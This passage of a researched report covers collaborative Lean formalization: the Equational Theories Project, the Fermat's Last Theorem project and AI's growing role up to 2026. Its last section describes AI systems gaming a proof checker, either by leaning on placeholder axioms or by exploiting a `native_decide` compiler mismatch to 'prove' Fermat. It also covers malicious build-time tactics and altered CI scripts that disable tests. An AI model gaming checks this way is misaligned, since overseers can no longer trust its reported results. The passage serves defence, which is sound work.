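The project's second goal was to determine which implications hold for finite magmas. At least 820 implications are false in general but true for finite magmas, including the one from Asterix to Obelix. One question and its mirror image remain open: does E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), imply E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, for finite magmas?

A single finite table that satisfies E677 and violates E255 would show that E677 does not imply E255 for finite magmas. The greedy construction produces an infinite magma with this property but does not seem to work for finite ones. Linear models cannot separate the two laws, and finite magmas that satisfy E677 are hard to find. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that this finite implication is false. The question was still open when they published their report in December 2025, and no solution seems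 to have appeared since.

Contributors obtained several proofs that the implication is true, but all were wrong. They meant to give Prover9 the assumption that, in a finite magma, multiplication by a fixed element reaches every element exactly when it never sends two elements to the same one. Under Prover9's conventions for which part of a formula a phrase such as "for all x" applies to, their input expressed a different, false assumption. The prover then correctly derived the conclusion from it. Misstating the assumption is the same kind of mistake as writing a faulty formal statement in Lean.

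### What language models and provers contributed

The language models available in 2024 and 2025 contributed little to the mathematics, although some participants had hoped they would generate many of the proofs. They helped write the first versions of the project's web tools, such as a graph browser, and GitHub Copilot completed some Lean code. Bolan and colleagues found that, for most of the difficult questions, the models produced no useful ideas that the human participants had not already had.

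In one reported exception, ChatGPT guessed a complete rewriting system for the law E3523, x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z). Such a system is a set of rules that simplify any expression to a unique final form. Two expressions are equal under the law exactly when their final forms agree, so the guess, which contributors could verify formally, resolved every question about what E3523 implies.

The automated provers did much more, but they often needed human guidance. To show that E1518 does not imply E47, contributors first constructed a magma with 232 members by theoretical means. The smallest counterexample has only 15. A plain search with Mace4, a companion program to Prover9 that looks for finite magmas, ruled out a counterexample with ten members in two and a half minutes but had not finished checking eleven after seven hours. The contributors then gave Mace4 two facts about finite magmas that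 satisfy E1518, one of them taken from the project's own graph. With these, it ruled out eleven members in less than a second, and after further adjustments it could easily handle size 15.

After the graph was nearly complete, some participants trained a small neural network to predict from the text of two laws whether one implies the other. It predicted unseen pairs with 99.7% accuracy when trained on 60% of the pairs, and with 92.2% accuracy when trained on only 0.1%. The network may have partly learned to exploit transitivity, and the participants had not yet run the experiment they proposed to test this. The accuracy is also less useful here than it sounds, because a 0.3% error rate across 22 million questions means about 66,000 wrong answers, far more than the thousand or so questions that the simple methods had not settled. The network doesn't produce proofs, although it might help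 decide which questions about longer laws a prover should try first.

Bolan and colleagues suspect that the early use of automated provers settled some implications for which people might have found more interesting proofs. For example, they developed a theory of the law E854 before finding finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary for the project. They would not have discovered the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. In related work, participants searched nearly 300 million laws with up to eight operations and identified 179 that each fully describe division in groups. As of December 2025, nobody had formalized these results in Lean.

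### The distillation challenge

In March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis began a competition to see whether the 22 million answers could be condensed into something a person could read. It was hosted by the SAIR Foundation, where Tao is a board member. Tao wrote in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that frontier AI systems could by then solve many of the project's questions with some effort, but they were expensive and gave little insight into where their answers came from. Small, cheap language models got about 50% of the answers right, no better than chance, and a good prompt raised this to 55–60%.

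In the first stage, contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap models give correct true-or-false answers. They could practise on 1,200 public problems, 1,000 of them random and mostly easy and 200 chosen to resist the obvious strategies. Submissions closed on 20 April. The organisers planned to admit the top 1,000 entries to the second stage, which also required a proof or counterexample for each answer, so a lucky guess would no longer earn credit. SAIR's *stage2-judge* software checks these proofs and counterexamples in Lean.

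Two published entries to the second stage rely mainly on the older kind of search. In *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) describe a program that tries quick methods first, including small tables and linear models, before longer searches for proofs and counterexamples. In their own tests, the official judge accepted its answers to all 1,889 public problems. The program could call a language model if everything else failed, but none of these answers needed one.

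Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result on public problems is weaker evidence than a hidden test would be. Their general search failed on twelve practice problems about one family of laws, so they stored a suitable nine-member table in the program. They also found, like the original project, that a little extra mathematics could help more than extra computing time. For one problem, a two-minute attempt found no counterexample. After they required that no row or column of the table repeat a value, the program found an eight-member table in 0.3 seconds.

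Kissas (2026) reports in *Rózsa* that the other program officially solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and came sixth. The top entries presumably all did about equally well, so the evaluation reveals little about which approach is best. The program searches for proofs by rewriting and for counterexamples among finite tables, again with a language model as an optional fallback. It includes only one fixed infinite magma, which it also tries in mirror image, and Kissas found that the program had limited success with problems that require infinite counterexamples.

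## How the Equational Theories Project admitted contributions

For about the first two days, Tao ran the Equational Theories Project as he had run PFR, with a list of outstanding tasks that he updated by hand. On 28 September 2024, updating the list was becoming "extraordinarily time-consuming" (Tao 2024, *Thoughts and impressions thread*). Shreyas Srinivas, who had also taken part in PFR, suggested a kanban board instead, a set of columns through which each task moves as people work on it. The project built one on GitHub, which hosted its repository. Srinivas, Pietro Monticone and Joachim Breitner joined Tao as maintainers.

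### From a task to a merged proof

Suppose a volunteer wants to formalize the eleven-member magma from the previous section, which shows that E1286 does not imply x = x ◇ x. They might first mention it on the Lean community's chat forum. A maintainer then posts the task as an issue, an entry in the repository's public to-do list, and adds it to the board's column of unclaimed tasks.

The next steps follow the rules that Tao (2024) drafted in *CONTRIBUTING.md* and Monticone rewrote on 1 October. The volunteer types `claim` under the issue. If nobody else has the task, a script assigns it to the volunteer and moves it to the next column. Each person may claim only one task at a time and can make it available again by typing `disclaim`.

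The volunteer writes the proof in a separate copy of the code, opens a pull request and links it to the task with another short comment. Continuous integration then rebuilds the project with the new code, runs the proofs through two further checking programs and confirms that they use only permitted axioms. When the volunteer marks the work as ready, the task moves to the review column. A maintainer then reads the code and may ask for changes.

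Finally, a maintainer merges the pull request into the main repository, and a script moves the task to the completed column. Other scripts extract the new result from the Lean code and update the public tally and the graph browser.

Scripts therefore handled the assignments, the board and the formal checks, while people chose the tasks, reviewed the code and decided what to merge. Bolan and colleagues say that this freed the organisers to help contributors and review their work, and that the Fermat project has since adopted the method. Nobody measured the time saved, and some of the early relief came from a better list and having three people to share the work. Tao already described task management as painless on the fourth day, before most of the automation was in place, and the rules of 1 October still included a request for patience because the maintainers were managing the board by hand.

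Contributors sometimes mistyped the commands, and the scripts also needed maintenance. On 10 October, Monticone (2024) added automatic replies to people who tried to claim an unavailable task. The next day he repaired the script that linked pull requests to tasks.

The board suited work that a maintainer could describe in advance, but many contributions didn't start from a task on it. On 27 September, Nicholas Carlini announced that he had generated 19,000 short proofs with a program, and said he hoped he wasn't duplicating anyone's work. Little more than an hour later, he had 54,000 proofs and had opened a pull request. Franklin Pezzuti Dyer sent in three implications from two old problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Bolan and colleagues attribute the project's success partly to people's freedom to start their own investigations without central approval.

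### What the maintainers still had to judge

In a discussion that Tao (2025) started in *Writing the paper*, contributor Alex Meiburg remarked that verification had made it unnecessary for participants to trust each other. This was true for proofs. Vlad Tsyrklevich, who lists no affiliation and wrote in the first week that he was new to Lean, opened more pull requests than anyone except Tao.

The maintainers still had many duties. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the principal investigator and senior postdoctoral researchers in a large experiment, who need to understand the whole project but have little time for its details.

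Their most important duty was to review definitions and theorem statements, because Lean cannot check that these express what was intended. The project's design made this easier than in most areas of mathematics. Contributors wrote each law once, and a custom command generated two Lean versions of it, one for work on particular magmas and one for general theorems about laws, along with theorems relating the two. Contributors also had to agree on conventions, such as which symbol to use for the operation and how to order the laws, since Lean accepts any consistent choice. Tao spent much of the sixth day on such questions and put some of them to a vote, because changing a convention later would be harder.

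Maintainers also reviewed proofs that the kernel had already accepted, partly to make sure they would still work after later changes to Mathlib. For example, the tactic `simp` simplifies an expression using many library lemmas. If a contributor uses it in the middle of a proof, a library update can change the simplified expression and break the steps that follow. Maintainers therefore made sure that such proofs named the lemmas explicitly. The kernel cannot do this because it checks proofs only against the current library. A separate script could probably find most of these cases, so this seems the easiest of the maintainers' duties to automate.

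Creating tasks was harder to automate. The project's README lists a script that finds theorems whose proofs would settle many other questions. But maintainers could not use it to judge whether a volunteer had a realistic chance of proving one, or to spot promising ideas in forum discussions. They also welcomed newcomers and helped people who were stuck, which required knowledge of both Lean and the mathematics. Srinivas could repair an early proof of a theorem in logic because he had once studied model theory, and wrote that he would not have felt confident otherwise.

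When the automation failed, a person had to notice and fix it, so Bolan and colleagues recommend having maintainers in several time zones. They also recommend keeping a regular log, because reconstructing a project's history from old messages and code changes would be extremely tedious. Tao kept one daily during the busiest period.

The maintainers were responsible for reviewing all the code, but there was too much for them to do so. The project had 500,000 lines at its peak, and some pull requests added more than 100,000 at once. Srinivas (2024) wrote in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil...* that for these pull requests he could only be sure that the code was properly included and compiled. A week later he said that having more maintainers might have improved the review of automated contributions.

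The proof checker replaced human vetting for most machine-generated proofs, which nobody could have read. This was safe as long as a maintainer had approved the definitions and the pull request changed only proofs. Pull requests that also changed a definition or a build script still needed careful human review.

### Errors outside the checker

In the second week, Tao asked participants how a faulty AI system or a mischievous person could compromise the project. Srinivas pointed out that this could happen by accident. Lean's build started from one top-level file and followed its imports, so if a maintainer merged a file that no other file imported, continuous integration would never compile it, and the repository would contain an unchecked proof. Daniel Weber suggested a script to confirm that every file was imported, as Mathlib does. Eric Wieser suggested changing a setting so that Lean would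 build every file, imported or not.

Srinivas also warned about suspicious changes to the continuous integration scripts, because someone who altered them could switch off the tests that pull requests had to pass. Nobody has formally verified these scripts, and Bolan and colleagues say that only testing and user reports can reveal their bugs. Tao himself kept breaking the build in the first week, as he had during PFR. On the eighth day he changed the repository's settings so that he too had to open pull requests and wait for the tests.

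The programs that listed open and conjectured implications posed a different problem. Bolan and colleagues give the example of an index error, in which a program looks up the wrong position in a list. An error of one position would turn a conjecture about E1286 into one about E1287. A single such mistake could add thousands of spurious conjectures to the project's list. Lean would reject a wrong proof of any of them, but it could not detect that the conjecture itself was unintended, so volunteers could work on it by mistake.

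On the seventh day of the project, a reporting error briefly led participants to believe that they had proved or conjectured the answers to 99.958% of the implications, and that about 9,000 remained open. The true figure was about 95%, so more than a million were still open.

Another error appeared in April 2025, the day after the project reached its main goal. Mario Carneiro, who wrote one of the independent checkers, ran a script for explaining why one law implies another. When he entered the trivial implication from E2 to itself, the script reported a contradiction. It had found one Lean theorem that a certain law does not imply E2 and another that it does. Tao asked whether the script was failing to distinguish finite magmas from infinite ones. The theorems' names suggest that it was, since only the second was labeled "Finite". A law can force every finite magma that satisfies it to have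 just one member and still allow a larger infinite one, so both theorems could be true. The contradiction arose only because a program outside Lean had combined them.

### Who did the work

Ecosyste.ms' *equational_theories*, a page of statistics about the repository, lists the accounts that had opened pull requests by September 2025. The full list adds up to 913 pull requests, but the page's headline total of 185 includes only some of them. Two automated accounts opened 19, and 59 other accounts opened the remaining 894.

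| Accounts | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tao | 267 | 30% |
| The next four | 237 | 27% |
| 24 accounts with 4 to 29 each | 341 | 38% |
| 30 accounts with 1 to 3 each | 49 | 5% |

Five people opened more than half of the pull requests, while half of the accounts together opened about one in twenty. Tao also opened 167 of the 253 issues that came from people, so although the project's mathematics was decentralised, one person still posted most of the tasks. Tao was aware of the risk of the project depending on him, and gave others written permission to continue it under different ownership if he became unable to run it.

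The number of pull requests is a crude measure of work. A corrected typo counts as much as 100,000 lines of proofs, and an argument that someone worked out on the forum counts only for the person who formalized it. It also misses most maintenance. Srinivas opened just 19 pull requests, although he spent much of the first weeks reviewing other people's.

### What the organisers would do differently

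Bolan and colleagues mainly advise having a team of maintainers and a procedure in place before announcing a project. They started with three maintainers, soon had four, and worked out the rules as contributions arrived. By the third day, Srinivas was poring over huge pull requests, and after two and a half weeks he concluded that maintenance was a full-time job.

Tao ran the project without funding. In October 2024 he wrote that anything larger would probably need paid maintainers. Carneiro disagreed and pointed to Mathlib, which is arguably larger and has relied mostly on volunteers. He argued that a project can keep growing as long as it recruits maintainers from its contributors at the same rate. Tao then withdrew his claim that there was a firm upper limit. Srinivas replied that Mathlib had taken years to train its maintainers and still had a long queue of pull requests, whereas a project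 that lasts a few weeks has to start with good maintainers. His objection seems right for such short projects, since contributions to this one came in far faster than anyone could learn to review them.

The small team also missed some poor design choices, such as duplicating Mathlib's free magma. The free magma consists of all the expressions that can be written with a given set of variables and ◇, such as x ◇ (y ◇ x), and the project needed it for general theorems about laws. Contributors developed its theory in Lean before they realised that Mathlib already had the concept, and by then they did not think it worth rewriting their code. The checker could not detect the duplication because both versions were correct.

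Another mistake was putting the initial list of laws in a single Lean file, which led to excessively large files. Tsyrklevich complained on the second day that loading the 4,694 definitions took a minute on his computer and slowed his searches. Bolan and colleagues say a better division into files would have avoided the problem.

Participants disagreed about whether to keep machine-generated proofs in the repository. Joe McCann, a software engineer, argued that it should not contain tens of thousands of lines that a script could regenerate. Srinivas preferred to keep them, because the script might produce something different next year, while a proof that Lean has checked stays correct. Breitner thought the project should also have provided a tested way to rerun the searches, and called its absence somewhat embarrassing. The proofs are valid without a way to rerun the searches, but having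 one would help anyone who wants to extend the work to longer laws.

### Authorship and responsibility

Tao at first wanted to publish the results under the project's name and list the participants separately, much as the Polymath projects had published under a pseudonym. Carneiro objected that the Polymath pseudonym had in practice drawn attention to the famous organisers. The list of contributors was on a website with no permanent host. Tao had been unable to include the Polymath papers in his university's formal reviews, and Carneiro noted that this problem hurt people early in their careers even more.

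The group decided to list the authors alphabetically under their real names. A companion document describes each author's contributions using CRediT, a standard set of categories that separates roles such as writing and software. Srinivas had warned that a more unusual arrangement could be risky for young researchers.

Contributors registered as participants or co-authors by opening a pull request that described their own work. The final paper has 34 authors, seven of whom list themselves as unaffiliated, and thanks the many other participants. There were fewer authors than contributors partly by design, because Tao had expected some people would not want to vouch for the accuracy of the whole report.

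The usual rules require every author to vouch for the whole report. Bolan and colleagues cite the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, which makes all authors jointly responsible for a paper. Srinivas had argued during the project that joint responsibility no longer makes sense for a hundred authors, since none of them can be sure that every contribution is sound.

Lean removes much of this difficulty for the formal proofs. Any author can rebuild the repository and confirm the theorems without knowing who wrote them. But the paper also includes explanations, statistics and unformalized results, for which the authors had to rely on each other. None of the 34 authors caught the inconsistent percentage for refutations from small tables. The CRediT categories help readers see who worked on what, but they do not relieve the other authors of responsibility.

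Srinivas also asked what would happen to a banned contributor's work. Tao thought the maintainers should remove it if this took only reasonable effort. If too much depended on it, they would keep it, explain why, and list the person in an appendix as a former contributor. He hoped the case would never arise. The problem would be about ethics and credit, since a ban would not make the contributor's proofs invalid.

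## The Fermat's Last Theorem project at Imperial College, 2024 to mid-2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in the 1990s, and number theorists do not doubt it. The statement fits on one line of Lean, but Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College number theorist who leads the formalization, estimates that the full proof would run to 2,000 or 3,000 pages. By comparison, PFR started from a 28-page paper. The Equational Theories Project needed hardly any definitions beyond a set with an operation, whereas much of the Fermat proof concerns objects that nobody had yet defined in Lean.

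### What Buzzard promised

Buzzard opened the project to volunteers during a seminar talk on 30 April 2024. The EPSRC, a British public research funder, pays for him to work on it full time for five years from October 2024. The project's README, *Fermat's Last Theorem* (Imperial College London), gives September 2029 as the end of the grant.

In the slides for that talk, *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard (2024) promised at least to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, but he did not promise a complete proof. The two papers that completed the original proof total only about 150 pages, but they cite a great deal of earlier work. He compared his goal to formalizing those papers without the work they cite, although he is following a newer proof.

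The repository states the older results as axioms. One file states a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s and leaves its proof, a paper of more than 100 pages, for someone else. If Buzzard reaches his goal, an axiom audit of Fermat's Last Theorem will list Mazur's theorem and the other assumptions by name. This is more informative than `sorryAx`, which shows only that something is missing.

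Buzzard also promised the EPSRC that he would contribute to Mathlib, according to a passage from his blog quoted on the forum Hacker News (ajs1998, 2026). He has said that Fermat's Last Theorem has no applications of its own, and that he chose it partly so that the objects of the Langlands programme, a group of conjectures central to modern number theory, would be defined in Lean. In 2024 he complained that he went to a number theory seminar every week and heard theorems that nobody could even state in Lean. In his experience, definitions enter Mathlib because somebody needs them for a project.

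### The route of the proof

Taylor planned the route in discussions with Buzzard, who had asked him for the cleanest modern proof with as little analysis as possible. The proof starts by assuming a counterexample. Older arguments cover n = 3 and n = 4, so the proof only needs to consider a^ℓ + b^ℓ = c^ℓ for a prime ℓ of at least 5. These numbers define the Frey curve, Y² = X(X − a^ℓ)(X + b^ℓ), which is an elliptic curve, so its points can be added together. Some points give zero when ℓ copies are added together, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers rearrange these points. Number theorists call this action a Galois representation. Because a, b and c appear only as ℓth powers, the representation has unusually good properties, which the rest of the proof uses to show that it cannot exist. Mazur's theorem rules out the case in which it breaks up into simpler pieces. In the remaining case,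 a modularity lifting theorem, used twice, connects the representation to automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. This leads to a related representation for the prime 3, which older estimates show is impossible.

The modularity lifting theorem is the main result that Buzzard's team has to prove. In 2024, he expected the proof to take several years. The team assumes Mazur's theorem and several hard theorems about automorphic forms.

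### What a definition costs

Some definitions take far more work to write in Lean than others. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) notes that defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines, while defining Riemannian manifolds (curved spaces with a notion of distance) took Mathlib's contributors many months of thought, experiment and review. Anyone who adds a definition to Mathlib is also expected to prove basic theorems about it, to show that other people can use it.

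The finite adeles, which the Fermat project needs to define automorphic forms, are an example of what can go wrong. For each prime p, the p-adic numbers are a number system in which a number is small if a high power of p divides it. The p-adic integers are the p-adic numbers of size at most 1. A finite adele is a list with one p-adic number for each prime p, where all but finitely many entries are p-adic integers. For example, the list with 1/6 as every entry is a finite adele, because 1/6 is a p-adic integer for every prime p except 2 and 3.

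The definition also has to specify when two adeles are close together. The usual rule for infinite lists only requires the entries to be close at finitely many chosen primes. The correct rule for adeles also requires the difference to be a p-adic integer at every other prime p.

Lean would accept either rule, but under the wrong one there would be no spaces of automorphic forms. In this project, an automorphic form is a function on a group built from the finite adeles. Each space of forms belongs to a subgroup that must be both open (it contains everything close enough to its members) and compact (roughly, its members cannot become arbitrarily large). Under the wrong rule, an open subgroup has no restriction at most primes, so it always has arbitrarily large members and is never compact. The theorem that every space of forms is finite-dimensional would then be true only because no such spaces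 exist, and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. People might discover the mistake only when they needed an actual space of forms, after writing many files that depend on the definition.

Contributors can guard against wrong definitions by proving theorems that would be false under them. *Formalising the local compactness of the adele ring* (2024) proves one such theorem and describes it as a key early result for the Fermat project.

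Even a correct definition may need more work. *Formalizing the Ring of Adèles of a Global Field* (2022) introduced the adeles in Lean and used them to state the main theorem of global class field theory, a major part of number theory, but the Fermat project needed more from them. *Formalising the local compactness of the adele ring* cites three changes that Buzzard made to Mathlib's finite adeles. He added basic theorems, then a topology (the rule for closeness), and later refactored the code, reorganising it without changing the mathematics. After a refactor, contributors may have to repair anything built on the old version. Mathlib does not guarantee that old code will keep working, and Buzzard has to maintain whatever he writes in the first year until the project ends.

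Two definitions with the same mathematical content can also differ in how convenient they are. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) deals with functions that behave like xⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! may be impossible. Textbooks define these functions only on an ideal, a certain kind of subset of the number system. The paper defines them on the whole system and sets them to 0 outside the ideal, much as Lean sets x / 0 to 0. If a belongs to two ideals I and J, the statement that the two versions agree at a is then `hI.dpow n a = hJ.dpow n a`. With the textbook definition, the left side would also need a proof that a belongs to I and the right side a proof that a belongs to J, and later theorems would need the same kind of proofs.

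Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with Salvatore Mercuri, Matthew Jasper, Maddy Crim, William Coram, Yaël Dillies and others to prove that certain spaces of automorphic forms are finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, and he could have assumed it, but he wanted the definitions involved to become part of Mathlib. By April 2026 the proof had no `sorry` left, and the group was moving the key definitions and results into the library.

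### How people take part

The launch talk described a process much like PFR's, in which Buzzard writes the blueprint and volunteers translate its proofs into Lean. Buzzard said that if a proof compiles, he can merge it without worrying that its author is a crank or has misunderstood the mathematics. Volunteers coordinate on the Lean community's chat forum, and the project has since adopted the Equational Theories Project's system for claiming and reviewing tasks.

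The first tasks included textbook facts about elliptic curves that were not in Mathlib. Undergraduates and master's students at Imperial also worked on definitions, including that of a Galois representation. In May 2025, Buzzard wrote in the forum thread *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)* (Buzzard, 2025) that he needed to write more of the blueprint, state more results with `sorry` and set more tasks, because this was an efficient way to involve other people. His pace limited the supply of work, as Tao's had during PFR. In the same thread, Shreyas Srinivas, a maintainer of the Equational Theories Project, advised him to divide the project into areas and make different people responsible for each.

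By December 2025, most of the gaps were major theorems, leaving few small lemmas for volunteers. When Buzzard split a theorem into parts, people often proved the small lemmas connecting the parts quite quickly. In April 2026 he expected that contributors to the next stage would probably need to be at least PhD students in number theory, although anyone could still open a pull request.

By then, Buzzard was also stricter about which proofs he would accept than his launch talk had suggested. He wrote in the thread that a clumsy AI-written proof, ten times longer than necessary, would be a step backwards even if it was correct, because he would have to maintain it for years. The Equational Theories Project had merged tens of thousands of machine-written proofs that nobody read, but few people had to build on them afterwards.

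### A mistake behind crystalline cohomology

Divided powers are the starting point of crystalline cohomology, a theory that Pierre Berthelot developed to study geometric objects in number systems where ordinary calculus would require impossible divisions. At Buzzard's suggestion, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández set out to formalize divided powers. The Fermat proof does not need all of crystalline cohomology, but Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández say it needs a construction called the divided power envelope.

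That construction depends on another, which Norbert Roby published in the 1960s. Roby's construction starts from a number system R and a module M over R, a collection of objects that, like vectors, one can add together and multiply by members of R. Adding formal divided powers for every member of M produces an algebra, Γ_R(M). The algebra is fairly simple to define, but it is hard to prove that divided powers exist throughout it, because different ways of calculating them might give different answers.

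In 1963 Roby had proved what happens to the algebra when one moves from R to another number system S:

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗_R M).

Here ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure, and S ⊗_R M is M extended so that members of S can multiply it. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, locate the mistake in Lemma 8 of Roby's 1965 paper, where he misquoted his own theorem as

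S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M).

Roby had left out the extension of M on the right. For example, let R be the real numbers and let both S and M be the complex numbers. M has two dimensions over the reals, so its extension has two complex dimensions, while M itself has only one. The algebra on the left therefore has two independent generators, but the one on the right has one. He used the false version to transfer divided powers from one algebra to another, so his proof had a gap.

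Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández discovered the gap while formalizing the proof and repaired it with another argument. Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a sound one in an appendix to their 1978 book on crystalline cohomology. Buzzard discussed the problem in a blog post on 11 December 2024, which a reader linked to in the online discussion *Ongoing Lean formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

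The theorem was true, and the mistake did not threaten the work that depended on it, but the mistake had been in print for almost sixty years. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note that specialists mostly treat these constructions as black boxes and that the full details take more than 100 pages, so few people had much reason to reread Lemma 8. Roby's mistake could not have gone unnoticed in Lean, because applying his 1963 theorem there gives only the isomorphism he actually proved.

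The repair was not yet fully formalized in December 2025. The Lean version still assumed as an axiom another of Roby's results, about the algebra of a module with a basis, so the kernel had checked the new argument only on that assumption.

This single episode cannot show how common such mistakes are. In the abstract of a May 2025 talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) mentioned that the project had found problems in some old mathematics. Nearly a year later, he said that everything in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem itself had seemed fine so far.

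### Progress and the use of AI up to July 2026

At the start of 2026, Buzzard gave a lecture course on the proof, in which he reduced Fermat's Last Theorem, on paper, to results from the 1980s and the modularity lifting theorem. He found nothing that particularly worried him. He or his PhD student Andrew Yang would then formalize the modularity lifting theorem, on which Yang had already made some progress. By the end of the year, Buzzard wanted a blueprint that started from Fermat's Last Theorem and worked backwards. The existing software was not ideal for this because its dependency graph used the same colour for a theorem the team had to prove and for Mazur's theorem, which the team planned to assume.

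He had been sceptical about AI from the beginning. In 2024 he said AI was rubbish at research mathematics but certain to improve, and he doubted that a machine would be able to turn the 1980s literature into working Lean code within five years. In May 2025 he could not think of an AI tool that would speed up the project. People who were good at using AI often offered to help, and in December he replied that they should formalize the results he was assuming, such as Mazur's theorem, because nobody else was working on them.

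By April 2026, AI systems could translate large amounts of ordinary mathematics into Lean, a process called autoformalization. In his talk that month, Buzzard gave two examples from March. The company Math Inc had formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, apparently in a week. A team that included Meta had formalized a 700-page textbook, also in a week, for $100,000. He joked that he could spend his grant on a cruise and then formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem in a week in 2028.

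He objected that these projects had been chosen carefully. Every definition they needed was either in Mathlib or easy to write, whereas the full Fermat proof required many difficult definitions that Mathlib lacked. He asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, a kind of automorphic form that he needed. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself. This was one informal trial, but it shows why definitions were harder to delegate than proofs. A system can keep trying until Lean accepts a proof, but an expert had to tell it each time that the definition was wrong.

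Buzzard then set two challenges for autoformalization: to prove Mazur's theorem, and to define certain moduli spaces, whose points correspond to higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. He was still confident of reaching his own goal by 2029 but could not see how anyone would formalize the whole proof by then. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, an AI model formalized the whole proof four months later.

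His opinion had begun to change earlier. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project, 2026), a July post on his blog, describes a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had produced it with a new OpenAI model and announced it on 26 June. The model wrote 1.2 million lines, about half the size of Mathlib, in three weeks. When Buzzard examined the code, he found proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory, whose formalization had seemed like a fantasy to him a year earlier. He thought some of the code was horrible and some was decent, and he concluded that large AI-written bodies of formal mathematics were inevitable.

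In July Buzzard also tried AI on part of the Fermat project, the theory of finite flat group schemes. He had two language models write an account of the theory based on classic papers, then gave the account to Logos, a company with an autoformalization tool. On the first day of a workshop, Logos reported that one claim was false and supplied a counterexample. The language models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read their account.

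The day after the workshop, a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated solution to an old question of Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He took less than five minutes to check that the 1,076-line file proved the right statement and compiled. This was quick because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, whose definitions he already trusted.

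## Checking submissions from authors who may cheat, 2024–2026

Buzzard could check the Lean file on Grothendieck's question quickly because he only had to read the statement and see that the file compiled. A successful build is strong evidence of a valid proof when the author was trying to write one, but weaker evidence when the author only wanted Lean to accept the file. The Lean manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead people or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

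An AI system can count as an author who may cheat even if it has no intention to deceive. Developers often train or instruct these systems to keep trying until Lean reports success, and they can make far more attempts than a person. Suppose one in 100,000 wrong attempts at a false lemma triggers a fault that lets it through. A person who makes ten attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the fault. A system that makes 200,000 attempts has an 86% chance, and it submits the attempt that compiled.

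A bad submission can get through in several ways, and each needs a different defence.

| What the submission does | Main defence |
|---|---|
| Adds an axiom | List the axioms behind the finished theorem |
| Runs code that tampers with Lean during the build | Build it in isolation, then check the stored proof again |
| Changes the statement or a definition | Compare it with a reference statement written beforehand |
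| Exploits a fault in the kernel | Check the proof with a second, independently written kernel |

### Axioms and the compiler

The simplest way to cheat is to assume the statement to be proved. An axiom audit exposes this by listing anything a proof assumes beyond the three standard axioms, such as the leftover `sorry` in the PFR project. AI-written proofs need the same audit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which an audit rejected 19 of one model's 44 compiled proofs on one benchmark because they relied on a placeholder.

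A less obvious axiom comes from the tactic `native_decide`. Lean can settle some questions by calculation, such as whether a finite table satisfies a law. With the ordinary tactic `decide`, the proof contains the calculation and the kernel repeats it. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds an axiom that the result is correct. This can be much faster, but the proof depends on the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. It also depends on any faster versions that libraries substitute for functions, which are supposed to behave identically to the originals. Independent checkers cannot test such a proof because they have no access to the compiler.

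Many of the Equational Theories Project's refutations were calculations on finite tables, but the project banned `native_decide`, so nobody had to trust the compiler.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows why such a ban is useful. It presents a very short Lean file that appears to prove the theorem by exploiting a function that extracts part of a text. If the part starts at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. The file uses `native_decide` to obtain the second answer, which gives Lean two contradictory results, from which any statement can be proved.

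Lean's editor showed its usual check marks beside the false theorem. The kernel had only accepted an axiom about what the compiled code returned, so it was not at fault. An axiom audit reveals the trick immediately because it lists a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself after five days.

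An audit's strictness depends on its list of permitted axioms. Older versions of Lean used the same few axioms for every compiled calculation, but since version 4.29 each theorem that uses `native_decide` gets its own axiom. A project can allow these axioms with a pattern that matches their names. The *verify proof* documentation for the company Axiom's proof-checking tool advises against this for untrusted code, because an author could give a harmful axiom a matching name.

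### Code that runs during the build

Compiling a Lean file runs some of the code in it. Authors can write their own tactics, which are programs that Lean runs on the computer building the project. A malicious tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking its proof.

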